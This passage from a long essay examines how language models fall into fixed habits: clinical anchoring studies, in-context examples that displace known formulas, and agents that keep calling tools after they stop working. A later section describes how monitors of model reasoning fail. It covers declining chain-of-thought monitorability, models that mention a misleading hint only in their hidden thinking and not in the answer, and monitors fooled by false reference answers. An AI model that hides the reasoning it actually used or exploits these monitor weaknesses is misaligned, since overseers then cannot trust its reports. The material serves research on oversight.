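|---|---|---|
| Tested for embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to the test, if done | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Embolism diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The last row is relevant to the base-rate objection. About the same share of patients turned out to have an embolism whether or not the nurse's note mentioned heart failure. Doctors would have been right to test patients less if the note had identified those at lower risk. Given the uncertainty in the comparison, the risk could have been up to about a fifth lower when the note mentioned heart failure, but testing was a third lower. So the doctors seem to have given the note more weight than it deserved, and some patients were diagnosed later as a result.

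The doctors may have been reacting to the patients instead of the note, since someone who tells the nurse "it's my heart failure again" will probably tell the doctor too. The records may also lack details that affected the decision. The doctors' error also differs from the one in MedEinst, because the doctors didn't look for evidence that a test could have provided, whereas the models were given the decisive evidence.

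A Dutch experiment resembles MedEinst more closely. In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), 36 hospital residents evaluated six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which looked like earlier cases but had different causes. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the lookalikes and 2.19 on the others. First-year residents did better on the lookalikes, scoring 2.03 against 1.42 on the others. The groups were small, but the pattern is similar to the riddle results, where models that knew the original better were more easily misled by the altered version. When the second-years reviewed the case findings in a structured way, their score on the lookalikes rose to 2.03.

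Learning in advance how similar diseases differ may also help, as ECR-Agent's search for distinguishing findings is supposed to. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and de Faria randomly assigned 91 residents in Brazil to compare either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice. After seeing a case of one disease, residents were twice as likely to wrongly repeat that diagnosis for a patient with a similar disease if they hadn't studied that group.

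The order of evidence can affect doctors' diagnoses. In *Why Do Doctors Make Mistakes?* (2014), 72 residents diagnosed cases that sometimes contained a striking but irrelevant clue to another disease. In complex cases, a clue at the start cut correct diagnoses from 43% to 18%, while one near the end made no significant difference. Models may be more easily misled by late clues. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) gave models misleading evidence at different points in a case, which lowered their final accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. An early clue still influenced them after all the genuine evidence had arrived, which looks like anchoring. But a misleading clue also swayed them when it came after they had enough evidence for the right diagnosis, which anchoring alone would not explain.

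## Habits formed within a session

The Dutch residents had seen the misleading cases only minutes before the lookalikes, much as Luchins's students had just learned their formula. Most tests of models so far have relied on solutions learned in training, but a model might also form a habit from a prompt or a conversation.

A conversation can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, because each new answer depends on all the text so far, including any worked examples and the model's own earlier answers. Researchers call the use of such examples in-context learning. It usually improves the answers, so developers often put a few examples in their prompts. But examples might steer a model away from a better method that it can already use.

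### Red herrings from a quiz show

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023) seems to be the first paper to look for Einstellung in language models. It uses puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants sort a wall of 16 clues into four connected groups of four. Each wall has one solution, but its writers add red herrings, clues that seem to belong together but don't. In one wall, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a group of historical figures, but Castro belongs with Canal Street, Chelsea and Darlinghurst in a group of gay districts.

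GPT-4 solved at most 7 of 494 walls, while the show's contestants solved 285. To find out how much the red herrings mattered, the researchers randomly swapped groups between walls, which broke up many of the planned false connections. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 then solved 59 walls, up from 6. On a third set, with plain dictionary categories and no deliberate red herrings, it solved 471.

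The random swap is the better comparison because it kept the original groups, whereas the dictionary categories also demand far less knowledge of British culture. The red herrings evidently did some harm, but they explain only part of GPT-4's difficulty, since it still failed 88% of the walls after the swap.

Misleading clues also differ from practice because GPT-4 saw all 16 clues at once, without first succeeding with a method it could keep using. The false connections came from associations it had learned in training, much as baseball terms misled people who knew the sport.

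Each wall has its own connections, so the solved walls in the prompt provided no method that would carry over to a new one. GPT-4 solved between 3 and 7 of the original walls with anywhere from zero to ten examples. Examples did seem to hurt it on the dictionary categories, where it solved 471 walls with no examples and 279 with three. But GPT-3.5 improved from 337 to 415 with the same change, so the cause of GPT-4's drop is unclear.

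### Long examples before a shortcut

Haq and colleagues (2025) came closer to Luchins's procedure. They used mathematics problems that a solver can work through in several steps or answer with a shortcut. A simple illustration is 37 × 25 × 4, which is much easier once you notice that 25 × 4 is 100. They tested GPT-4o and two Llama models, and varied whether examples of the long method or the short one came first.

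In *Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities*, a review of 101 papers, Zhong, Song and Li (2026) report that the long examples made the models more accurate but did not significantly reduce the number of steps in their solutions. They conclude that the models show a significant mental set.

The result only weakly supports that conclusion. If practice had created a set, the models should have taken more steps after long examples than after short ones or none. The step count hardly changed, which suggests that they would have used long solutions anyway. Asking for a chain of thought also led the models to use long calculations where a shortcut was available, so some of the extra steps may come from the habit of showing their working.

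The gain in accuracy isn't evidence against a mental set, because the long method also works on these problems. The researchers would need an extinction problem to show that the examples had done any harm.

### Examples that displace a known formula

Better evidence that a prompt can change a model's method comes from *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind ReasoningTrap. The paper introduces 60 science problems that a model can solve with a textbook formula. In one, the model gets temperature readings from a cooling object and must predict when the object will reach 30°C. Newton's law of cooling gives the answer once the model has worked out the surrounding temperature and the rate of cooling.

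GPT-5.2 attempted each problem 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten examples. The examples followed the same formula but gave only the inputs and the correct answer. GPT-4o classified each attempt as deriving its answer from the formula, fitting a pattern to numbers, or mixing the two. Its labels matched those of human readers in 96 of 100 cases.

| Field | Formula only, no examples | Formula only, ten examples | Correct, no examples | Correct, ten examples |
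|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 100.0% | 80.3% | 88.3% | 72.7% |
| Chemistry | 91.8% | 81.3% | 66.0% | 59.8% |
| Physics | 99.8% | 93.8% | 85.0% | 85.2% |
| Biology | 87.8% | 74.7% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Geoscience | 85.7% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 68.7% |

With examples, GPT-5.2 relied on the formula alone less often in every field. In one economics problem, it had to find the consumer surplus, a measure of how much buyers gain from a market. Without examples, the model derived the correct value, 1,481.5. With them, it still worked out the quantity sold, but then estimated the surplus by interpolating linearly between the two nearest examples, which gave 1,544.8. This method was wrong because the surplus rises with the square of the quantity and also depends on the slope of demand.

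One example lowered accuracy in economics from 88.3% to 76.4%, and twenty lowered it only slightly further, to 74.2%. Crooks and McNeil's students also changed their behaviour sharply after one practice problem. Three other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, also did worse in economics when given examples.

None of three interventions restored GPT-5.2's lost accuracy on the economics problems. It got 69.2% right when the prompt warned it not to fit patterns from the examples, 62.9% when it checked its answers from first principles, and 75.4% when it stated the formula before seeing the examples.

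The change of method explains only part of the drop in accuracy. In economics, 482 of the 600 attempts with examples still used the formula alone, and 78% of those were correct, compared with 88% without examples. These attempts account for about half of the drop, so the examples seem to have interfered in some other way.

Following the examples can also be sensible. In a geoscience problem about sediment settling through water, GPT-5.2 used the right law but subtracted a "depth shift" that it should have added. The examples showed which reading was correct. Part of the improvement in geoscience may therefore come from examples clearing up ambiguous questions.

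The experiment also differs from Luchins's in that his students kept using a formula they had practised, whereas GPT-5.2 replaced a formula it could already use with estimates prompted by the examples. Another condition came closer to practice, with ten fully worked solutions to other problems in the same field. Accuracy in economics was then 77.5%, still 11 points lower than with no examples. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports a related effect in logic and mathematics problems, where correct examples lowered accuracy if they differed in kind from the question.

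Jang, Park and colleagues also replaced the scientific terms with invented names. Accuracy without examples in the prompt fell to between 2.5% and 14%. They take this as a sign that models recall formulas by recognising words. But without the scientific terms, a question may no longer show which law applies, so someone who knew the law could fail too. A control that presents the same problem in different terms avoids this only if it states every rule the solver needs.

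### When the rule changes without notice

People taking the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test repeatedly find that a rule that worked has stopped working, as Luchins's students did with the method they had learned when they reached the extinction problem. They match cards by colour, shape or number, and learn only whether each choice was right. In the version used in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the rule changes after eight correct choices in a row. Participants know that it can change, but not when.

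Zhong and colleagues describe three such studies from 2025, in which some models matched or beat people overall. In the study with the eight-choice rule, however, the models' mistakes more often came from following the old rule, while people's looked like brief lapses of attention. Newer models do better. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the models that identified the rules effectively, while weaker models still kept following old rules or applied new ones inconsistently. One of the test's measures counts a rule as learned only after three correct answers in a row. A test of set needs some such check, because a solver can't persist with a rule it never learned.

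### Tools that stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applied the same idea to agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. On each turn, a simulated user asks the agent to arrange a meeting. The agent has three groups of five tools for finding a free time. All 15 do the same job under different names, but only one group works at any moment, and the others return a failure message. The agent isn't told when the working group changes, so it has to try another group when its calls start failing.

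Group A works for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye's program then saves the session and continues it in three branches. A works again in the first, C works for the first time in the second, and B keeps working in the third, which is the no-shift control. Because all three branches share the same history, a difference between their average results points to the change as the cause. After another 25 turns, each branch with a change splits into three again for the last 25 of the session's 90 turns. Each model went through the whole tree 16 times.

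The accuracy measure uses the share of calls for a free time that go to the working group. Ye calculates this share, s, for each stage after the first, and multiplies the results:

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ

An agent that sends 80% of these calls to B while B works, and then 50% to C after the next change, scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Ye also counted how often the agent completed the task, which requires at least one call to the working group, regardless of the agent's other calls. The table compares the three branches after the first split. The first figure is accuracy, which also includes B's earlier stage, and the second is the share of tasks completed in the branch's own 25 turns.

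| Model | B goes on working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.82 / 94% | 0.41 / 75% | 0.38 / 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.64 / 80% | 0.45 / 74% | 0.15 / 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 / 98% | 0.27 / 100% | 0.14 / 87% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.22 / 100% | 0.31 / 99% | 0.06 / 60% |

Either change cut DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy by about half compared with the control. It tended to pick one group early and stay with it. In one run, it was still calling two tools from group A at the end of B's stage, and it kept calling them for all 25 turns after the switch to C. It wrote "All failed" in its reasoning, then took meeting times from a tool meant for comparing time zones.

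MiMo-V2.5, a smaller open-weight model, usually mixed groups. In one run, it reacted to the switch to C by making eight calls to A and B instead of its usual three. It never tried C, and drafted an email saying that no time was available.

### Clinging to one tool or calling them all

An agent can score low without being stuck on a tool that has stopped working. GPT-5.5 scored 0.28 in the control, where nothing had changed, and 0.27 when A came back, though it completed nearly every task in both cases. It often called the working group along with another one, so only about 52% of its calls counted in each stage, and 0.52 × 0.52 is 0.27.

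Extra calls take time but protect against a tool that fails, so this behaviour can be reasonable. The behaviour also depends on what the agent believes the tools are for. In a separate test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five on every turn when their descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but about one per turn when the descriptions presented them as rival providers.

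To identify real clinging, Ye checked which runs had settled on B, with at least 80% of their calls going to B in the last five turns before C took over. DeepSeek had settled in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10, but GPT-5.5 and MiMo in only 2 each. After the change, the settled DeepSeek runs left out C on 36% of turns and the settled Gemini runs on 71%, nearly always going back to B instead. MiMo also missed C often, but it had rarely formed the habit. The DeepSeek and Gemini results are the closest match to Luchins's extinction problem in any of these studies, because the habit formed during the session and persisted after it stopped working.

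Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, behaved like GPT-5.5 when C took over. It completed 99% of the tasks but sent just a third of its calls to C.

### An instruction to switch

Ye then added an instruction to keep using the tool that had last succeeded, change groups as soon as it failed, and avoid mixing groups in the same turn. Each model repeated the test eight times with this instruction. The accuracy figures below are averages over the different branches.

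| Model | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, with instruction | Turns that left out C, usual prompt | Turns that left out C, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

GPT-5.5's rise from 0.14 to 0.86 exaggerates how much better it adapted, since the instruction also told it to stop making the extra calls that had lowered its score. DeepSeek's improvement is better evidence about clinging, because it had been leaving out C on more than a third of turns and then stopped. In one run with the instruction, DeepSeek tried B, A and C in order on the turn when the change happened, then used only C.

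Luchins's "Don't be blind" warned people without telling them what to do, whereas this instruction states the winning strategy. The results therefore can't show that a model would find the strategy by itself, but they do show that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek were able to switch. The other two models hardly changed when given the same instruction.

Vague error messages don't seem to be the main obstacle. Ye reran one branch with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable, and neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek scored higher, though this check had only four or five runs per model.

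### The missing water-jar test

No published study appears to have given a recent language model Luchins's series of jar problems. Zhong and colleagues searched for papers up to March 2026, and the direct test of mental set they describe is by Haq and colleagues.

Two other tests include individual jar problems without first giving the model practice on one method. *Enhancing LLM Problem Solving with REAP* includes a question about measuring 4 gallons with jugs that hold 3, 5 and 4 gallons. OpenAI's o1-preview correctly answered that you fill the 4-gallon jug, and offered further help if the questioner had meant to rule that out. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses problems with two jugs to test whether models can keep track of a series of pours.

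A proper test would need new numbers, because Luchins's problems are in print and may be in the training data. New problems are easy to generate. If the target is A − C, the long formula also works whenever B = 2A + C. For example, with jars of 31, 66 and 4 and a target of 27, both methods succeed, since 66 − 31 − 8 = 27 and 31 − 4 = 27. If the 66 is changed to 80, the short method still works, but the long formula gives 41. Changing that one number turns a critical problem into an extinction problem, as moving one bishop did on the chessboard.

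The model would solve the practice problems itself, in one conversation, and be told after each whether it was right. Experimenters could vary the amount of practice from 0 to 40 problems, as Crooks and McNeil did. They would also need a group that practised on unrelated arithmetic, in case a long conversation alone makes a model less flexible. After the practice, they could copy the conversation and put the critical problem in one copy and the extinction problem in the other, so that neither affected the other.

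Scoring would have to record the pourings as well as the answers. Some runs should state that any method is acceptable, because a model might otherwise take the practice problems as an instruction to keep using the same method, as some of Luchins's participants did. The test should be run with reasoning both on and off, because a model that can reason before answering could try every combination of three jars and find the short method even if the habit was strong.

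## Checking reasoning that may follow a template

A monitor often has little evidence beyond tidy reasoning and a confident answer. If the problem resembles a famous one, the reasoning may be tidy because it follows the famous solution. The monitor's conclusions depend on whether template capture is visible in the text and whether a second model would notice it. Researchers have also looked for signs of recall inside the network.

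### Old material in right answers

On the trivialised chameleon puzzle, o1 gave the correct answer, but its written reasoning relied on remainders, which shows template capture. A grader with an answer key would pass the answer, but a reader could find the gap in the argument by asking which chameleons have to meet.

Such answers are common in some models. Malek and colleagues found material from the original puzzle in 13 of GPT-4o's 19 correct answers to the trivialised puzzles and in 12 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 27. The proportions were much lower for o1 (6 of 58) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (4 of 61). Some of this material may have been harmless, because the readers counted unnecessary steps as well as mistaken ones. But a correct answer from GPT-4o was weak evidence that it had worked from the new problem.

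Captured reasoning doesn't always contain visible leftovers from the original puzzle. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often gave only a final answer, and when it was wrong, it was usually the original puzzle's answer. Some of o1's wrong answers also contained no leftovers. Those errors may have had another cause, or the capture may have left no trace in the text. Recognising leftovers also requires knowing the original puzzle, as does using the contamination ratio.

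Some reasoning may never appear in writing. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for useful monitoring. The model must need its written reasoning for hard problems, write it in readable language, and write what it actually computes. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and must do so better with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone.

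The first condition already looks less secure. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning remains legible and informative.

### Deleting one step

If an answer depends on the written steps, taking one out should sometimes change it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried this on 16 models. They deleted one sentence of a model's reasoning at a time and had the model answer again. Necessity is the share of deletions that changed the answer. They also showed the model each sentence by itself, and sufficiency is the share of sentences that were enough to produce the original answer. The two combine into one score:

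score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

The table gives necessity first, then sufficiency, for judging whether a short review is positive or negative and for school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% / 91.4% | 4.8% / 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5% / 79.5% | 1.4% / 90.9% |
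| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |

On the reviews, o4-mini scores 0.883 × (1 − 0.016) = 0.87 and GPT-5.4 scores almost zero. When no particular step matters, Basu and Chakraborty call the reasoning "scaffolding" if writing it out improves accuracy and "decorative" if it doesn't. Kimi K2.5's reasoning on the arithmetic problems fits "scaffolding", because the model solved 2% of them without written reasoning and 96% with it, but deleting a step rarely changed its answer.

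Necessity can be low without template-following if the model can reach the answer in more than one way. On 486 medical questions, deleting a step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. But a step that repeats a finding from the question adds little, because the model can still get that finding from the question. Necessity was higher when the evidence conflicted. For Claude Opus, it was 3% on reviews with a single cue and 35% on reviews with conflicting cues, such as praise for the story and criticism of the acting.

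Basu and Chakraborty reply that a necessity of 0.1% would require at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which they consider implausible, but two routes are enough. If each route leads to the answer by itself, deleting a step from one leaves the other intact, so necessity is zero.

The high scores are doubtful too. A review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched only 1.6% of the time when given a single sentence of its reasoning. It may often have returned no usable answer, which would count as a change. Kimi K2.5 may have had the same problem, since its accuracy on the reviews without written reasoning was only 3%, although the researchers tried three prompt formats and concluded that formatting wasn't the cause.

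Even a perfect version of this test would not detect template capture, because it measures whether the answer depends on the text, not whether the argument is right. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed the chameleon puzzle because it miscalculated one remainder. Deleting that step might well have changed its answer, and the test would then have counted the step as genuine reasoning. If deleting steps rarely changes the answer (low necessity), the model may have had its answer before it started writing, but the same result can occur on easy problems, and trivialised puzzles are designed to be easy.

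### What the model tells the user

Some systems write private reasoning and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 12 open-weight reasoning models. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

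The words appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of these cases, in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The thinking-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

A monitor that read only the answers would therefore have missed most of the mentions. But a keyword match is not necessarily an admission of using the hint, because the search included words such as "pattern" and "source", which also occur in ordinary reasoning. The search could also miss a paraphrase. Some models might have chosen the same wrong option without the hint. An answer of one or two sentences also leaves out most of the thinking just to be brief.

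A remembered puzzle is harder to find than a hint because it isn't in the prompt. The model may still name it, as o1 did with the Linda problem, so a monitor should search the thinking for the names of famous problems. Not finding one is only weak evidence that the model didn't rely on a remembered puzzle, since even the chess players who sincerely reported searching for another mate were wrong about where they had looked.

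### A monitor that has the answer

Evaluations often give a monitor the correct answer. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether having the answer helps a monitor check the reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 237 step-numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and language models separately looked for the first false step in the solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing who had proposed each label. The final labels identified 130 sound solutions, 83 with wrong answers, and 24 with correct answers despite an error in the reasoning.

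Eight models then acted as monitors. In one condition, they saw only the question and the solution. In another, they also saw the correct answer, with a warning that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flagged and the share of sound solutions that it passed. The other rows cover only the 107 flawed solutions.

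| Average for the monitors | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 63.7% | 79.6% |
| Named the exact first false step | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Named a step after the first false one | 20.9% | 34.7% |
| Missed the error | 38.3% | 16.5% |

The supplied answer helped monitors notice that there was an error more than it helped them find it. They also placed the first error too late more often, as one would expect if they worked backwards from the conclusion.

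For solutions with wrong answers, the detection rate rose by 30 percentage points. For the 24 solutions with correct answers and flawed reasoning, it changed by −8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −20 to +3. So the supplied answer showed no sign of helping with cases like o1's chameleon argument. A program that only compared final answers would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass every sound one. Its balanced accuracy would be (83/107 + 1) / 2 = 88.8%, higher than the monitors' average.

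Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the monitors false answers labelled as correct, without changing the solutions. When the false answer matched a wrong solution's conclusion, the share of solutions that monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first false step unaided. Given the matching false answer, monitors passed the same solution in 98 of those cases, compared with 2 when given the true answer.

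The opposite change made monitors report errors that weren't there. When a false answer conflicted with a sound solution, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor placed the error in a step of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. The grader that had the car-wash requirement similarly marked correct answers wrong.

Stronger monitors were no less vulnerable to false answers. Claude Fable 5 had the best balanced accuracy without an answer, but the share of wrong solutions it flagged fell from 83% to 19% when it saw the matching false answer. Trusting an answer labelled as correct is reasonable if the label is reliable. But Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer faulty for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely, so the problem can arise even when nobody deliberately supplies a false answer.

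A monitor that remembers a famous puzzle may be in much the same position, because the original answer it remembers agrees with the captured solution it is supposed to check. The physics study did not test this case, which differs in that a remembered answer isn't labeled as correct.

The result for the 24 correct answers is also imprecise, and most of the errors in their reasoning mattered little. The models later corrected some errors, and others were in side remarks. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question was, in effect, whether attaching a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the amplitude falls and answered "down", which is correct only because the mute's mass also lowers the frequency.

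### Accepting another model's working

In *RiddleBench*, Halder, Saji and colleagues (2026) took puzzles about seating plans, orderings, family relationships and codes from practice papers for Indian government exams. They asked QwQ-32B to judge flawed solutions by DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B identified the flaw in 44.1% of cases, accepted the reasoning in 45.2%, and ran out of tokens in the rest. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had misread a clue about relative positions, but QwQ-32B described the reasoning as "a logical step-by-step deduction".

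When QwQ-32B re-examined solutions it had wrongly accepted, it reversed its verdict in only 4.4% of cases, upheld it in 44.3%, and ran out of tokens in the rest. It accepted its own flawed reasoning more often, in 67.7% of cases, and caught the flaw in 17.3%.

Every solution in these tests was flawed, so the results don't show whether QwQ-32B can tell good reasoning from bad. A judge that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Halder and colleagues attribute QwQ-32B's poor result on its own solutions to self-confirmation bias, but the difficulty of the puzzles could also explain it. QwQ-32B had just failed every puzzle behind its own flawed solutions, but it can solve some of the puzzles behind DeepSeek-R1's. A fairer comparison would use only puzzles that both models had failed.

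### Models that fail on the same puzzles

Checking one model's reasoning with a second model can add little if both fail on the same problems. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 255 puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. For 193 of these, every model completed its attempt without a technical error. GPT-6.1 failed 45 of the 193, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 54 (28%). Opus failed 33 (73%) of the 45 puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, compared with about 13 expected if the failures had been unrelated.

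Difficulty alone can produce this pattern, even though it looks like a shared blind spot. Suppose there are 100 puzzles, 60 easy and 40 hard. Two models solve all the easy ones, and each fails 70% of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each model therefore fails 28 of the 100. But if one model has failed a puzzle, the puzzle must be hard, so the other has a 70% chance of failing it too. These invented numbers are close to the real ones, and they assume no shared template.

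Matching wrong answers would be better evidence, especially if both models gave the original answer to an altered puzzle. It would also be better evidence if both models failed a puzzle in its familiar wording but solved the same puzzle in unfamiliar wording. Sharma and colleagues compared which puzzles the models failed, not which wrong answers they gave, and didn't use altered versions of famous puzzles. All nine models failed 17 of the 193 puzzles, but these seem to have been hard in themselves. Many involved ciphers or hidden messages, and only three were riddles, although riddles made up 75 of the full set.

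The overlap in failures is a problem for an overseer whatever its cause, because a second model helps least on the puzzles the first one fails. The choice of second model makes some difference. The older Claude Opus 4.8 solved 18 of the puzzles that GPT-6.1 failed, while Opus 5.5 solved 12. The two Claude Sonnet models had the most similar failures of any pair. Of the 193 puzzles, 91.2% were solved by at least one of the nine models, but an overseer who doesn't know the answers would still have to work out which model was right.

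### Recall and computation inside the network

With an open-weight model, researchers can bypass the text and examine the numbers that the network computes as it reads a question. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there for a difference between recall and reasoning. They recorded the activity at the end of each question, just before the model began its answer, in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Some questions called for reasoning, such as school arithmetic, and others for recall, such as naming a capital city. GPT-4o sorted a mixed set of exam questions into the two groups. The researchers then subtracted one average from the other:

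r = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on recall questions

The result is a direction in the space of possible activity, and a question's position along it indicates which group the question resembles. For Llama 3 8B, this position correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed.

To test whether the direction affects the answers, Hong and colleagues added a multiple of r to the models' activity as they answered. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems rose from 49.0% to 53.1%. Subtracting a multiple of r reduced accuracy more on versions of these problems with changed numbers than on the well-known originals. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised some of the originals and so needed less reasoning to answer them.

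An overseer could not easily use this method. The researchers chose which way to push the model based on the type of question, so they had to know in advance which approach was appropriate. They also studied only small models giving short answers, and their labels describe the questions, not how the model solved them.

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested how much a probe's ability to separate reasoning questions from recall questions comes from their wording. On 400 questions of similar length, a probe of the small model Qwen3-0.6B classified 99.75% correctly, but a classifier given only the words of the questions got 96% right. Arithmetic problems and trivia use different vocabulary, so the probe could reach most of its accuracy without any information about how the model thinks.

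Nabi also compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. A probe fitted to the new version still worked almost perfectly, but the average similarity between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. An overseer would therefore have to refit the probe after each round of training.

Probes that look for memorised test questions have a similar weakness, because they can use any difference between the questions a model has seen and those it hasn't. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers took both groups of questions from the same dataset and trained a model on one group. One probe scored 54.0 on questions that had appeared once in training and 51.9 on those that had appeared twice, where 50 is chance. Outsiders can't check which questions were in the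 training data of most commercial models, so *LogitTrace* (2025) uses substitute labels, along with experiments that add known questions to the training.

Another approach is to interfere with a model's written reasoning and its memory, which *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) did both separately and together. According to Basu and Chakraborty's summary, the two compete to produce the answer. Models trained on a larger model's outputs tended to rely on memory, then wrote plausible reasoning to justify what they had retrieved.

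Even a reliable detector of recall could miss template capture. In the chameleon puzzle, o1 recalled a method rather than an answer. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) classes applying a familiar procedure to a new problem as generalisation, even if the model has seen many similar problems. By that standard, o1 was reasoning, although the new puzzle didn't require the method it used.

A more relevant probe would compare altered puzzles that a model solved by a suitable method with altered puzzles where it followed the old solution. Both groups would closely resemble famous puzzles, so vocabulary differences would matter less. The comparison would still need to control for difficulty.

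### Checks that do not share the familiarity

A monitor can write down the problem's conditions and question before it sees any solution, then compare each step with those notes. In the altered river puzzle, the notes would include that the boat carries 300 kg and the load weighs 290 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's claim that the group couldn't cross together contradicts them. Asking the solver to restate the condition is not enough, because models in ReasoningTrap did so and then overrode it.

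The monitor should also reach a verdict before it sees a reference answer. When Yeadon and colleagues' monitors did this and could then revise their verdicts, they identified the exact first false step in 41.8% of flawed solutions, compared with 37.9% when they had the answer from the start. But most of their corrections still came from comparing the solution's conclusion with the reference answer. After seeing that answer, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the flawed solutions with correct answers.

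A more independent check is to rewrite the problem, changing only its surface details, and give it to a fresh copy of the model without the first solution. If the logic is unchanged and the two answers disagree, at least one is wrong. The rewrite needs checking too, because a model rewriting an altered version of a familiar puzzle might restore the original condition. About a quarter of the puzzles that models rewrote for Malek and colleagues needed more than minimal editing.

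Agreement between the two answers is less informative, since a model can recognise a puzzle's structure in a new story. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) makes the related point that paraphrasing counters word-for-word memorisation, but detecting memory that isn't tied to one wording requires genuinely new material.

A short program can check the answer without the familiar argument about remainders, so the fame of the original puzzle has no effect on the result. With 47 chameleons in three colours, there are only 1,176 possible sets of counts. The program can start from 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon, follow every possible meeting, and find that all 47 can turn maroon after 15 meetings.

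The program's answer still depends on its input. If a model enters 13 purple chameleons out of habit, the program will answer no, which is correct for the puzzle entered but not necessarily for the one asked. A proof checker, which verifies every step of a formal proof, has the same limitation. It can confirm that a conclusion follows from the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question in words.

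Someone therefore has to compare the formal statement with the original text. For the chameleons, that means checking three numbers and one rule, which is much easier than checking an argument about remainders. The comparison is harder when the decisive condition is unstated. A formal version of the car-wash question might include the distance and the effort of walking and driving but leave out where the car is, in which case the program would recommend walking.

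## Building a test for template capture

Measuring how often a model falls back on a famous solution requires testing it on many famous puzzles, each in several versions that differ in known ways, rather than checking single answers. No published study appears to combine all the controls needed to compare the versions.

### Versions of one puzzle

The puzzle about 100 closed lockers, in which person n changes every nth locker, makes a convenient example.

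| Version | What the text describes | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 people take a turn | 10 open |
| Altered | Only the first 2 people take a turn | 50 open |
| Re-dressed | 100 books lie face down, one librarian turns over every book and another turns over every second book | 50 face up |
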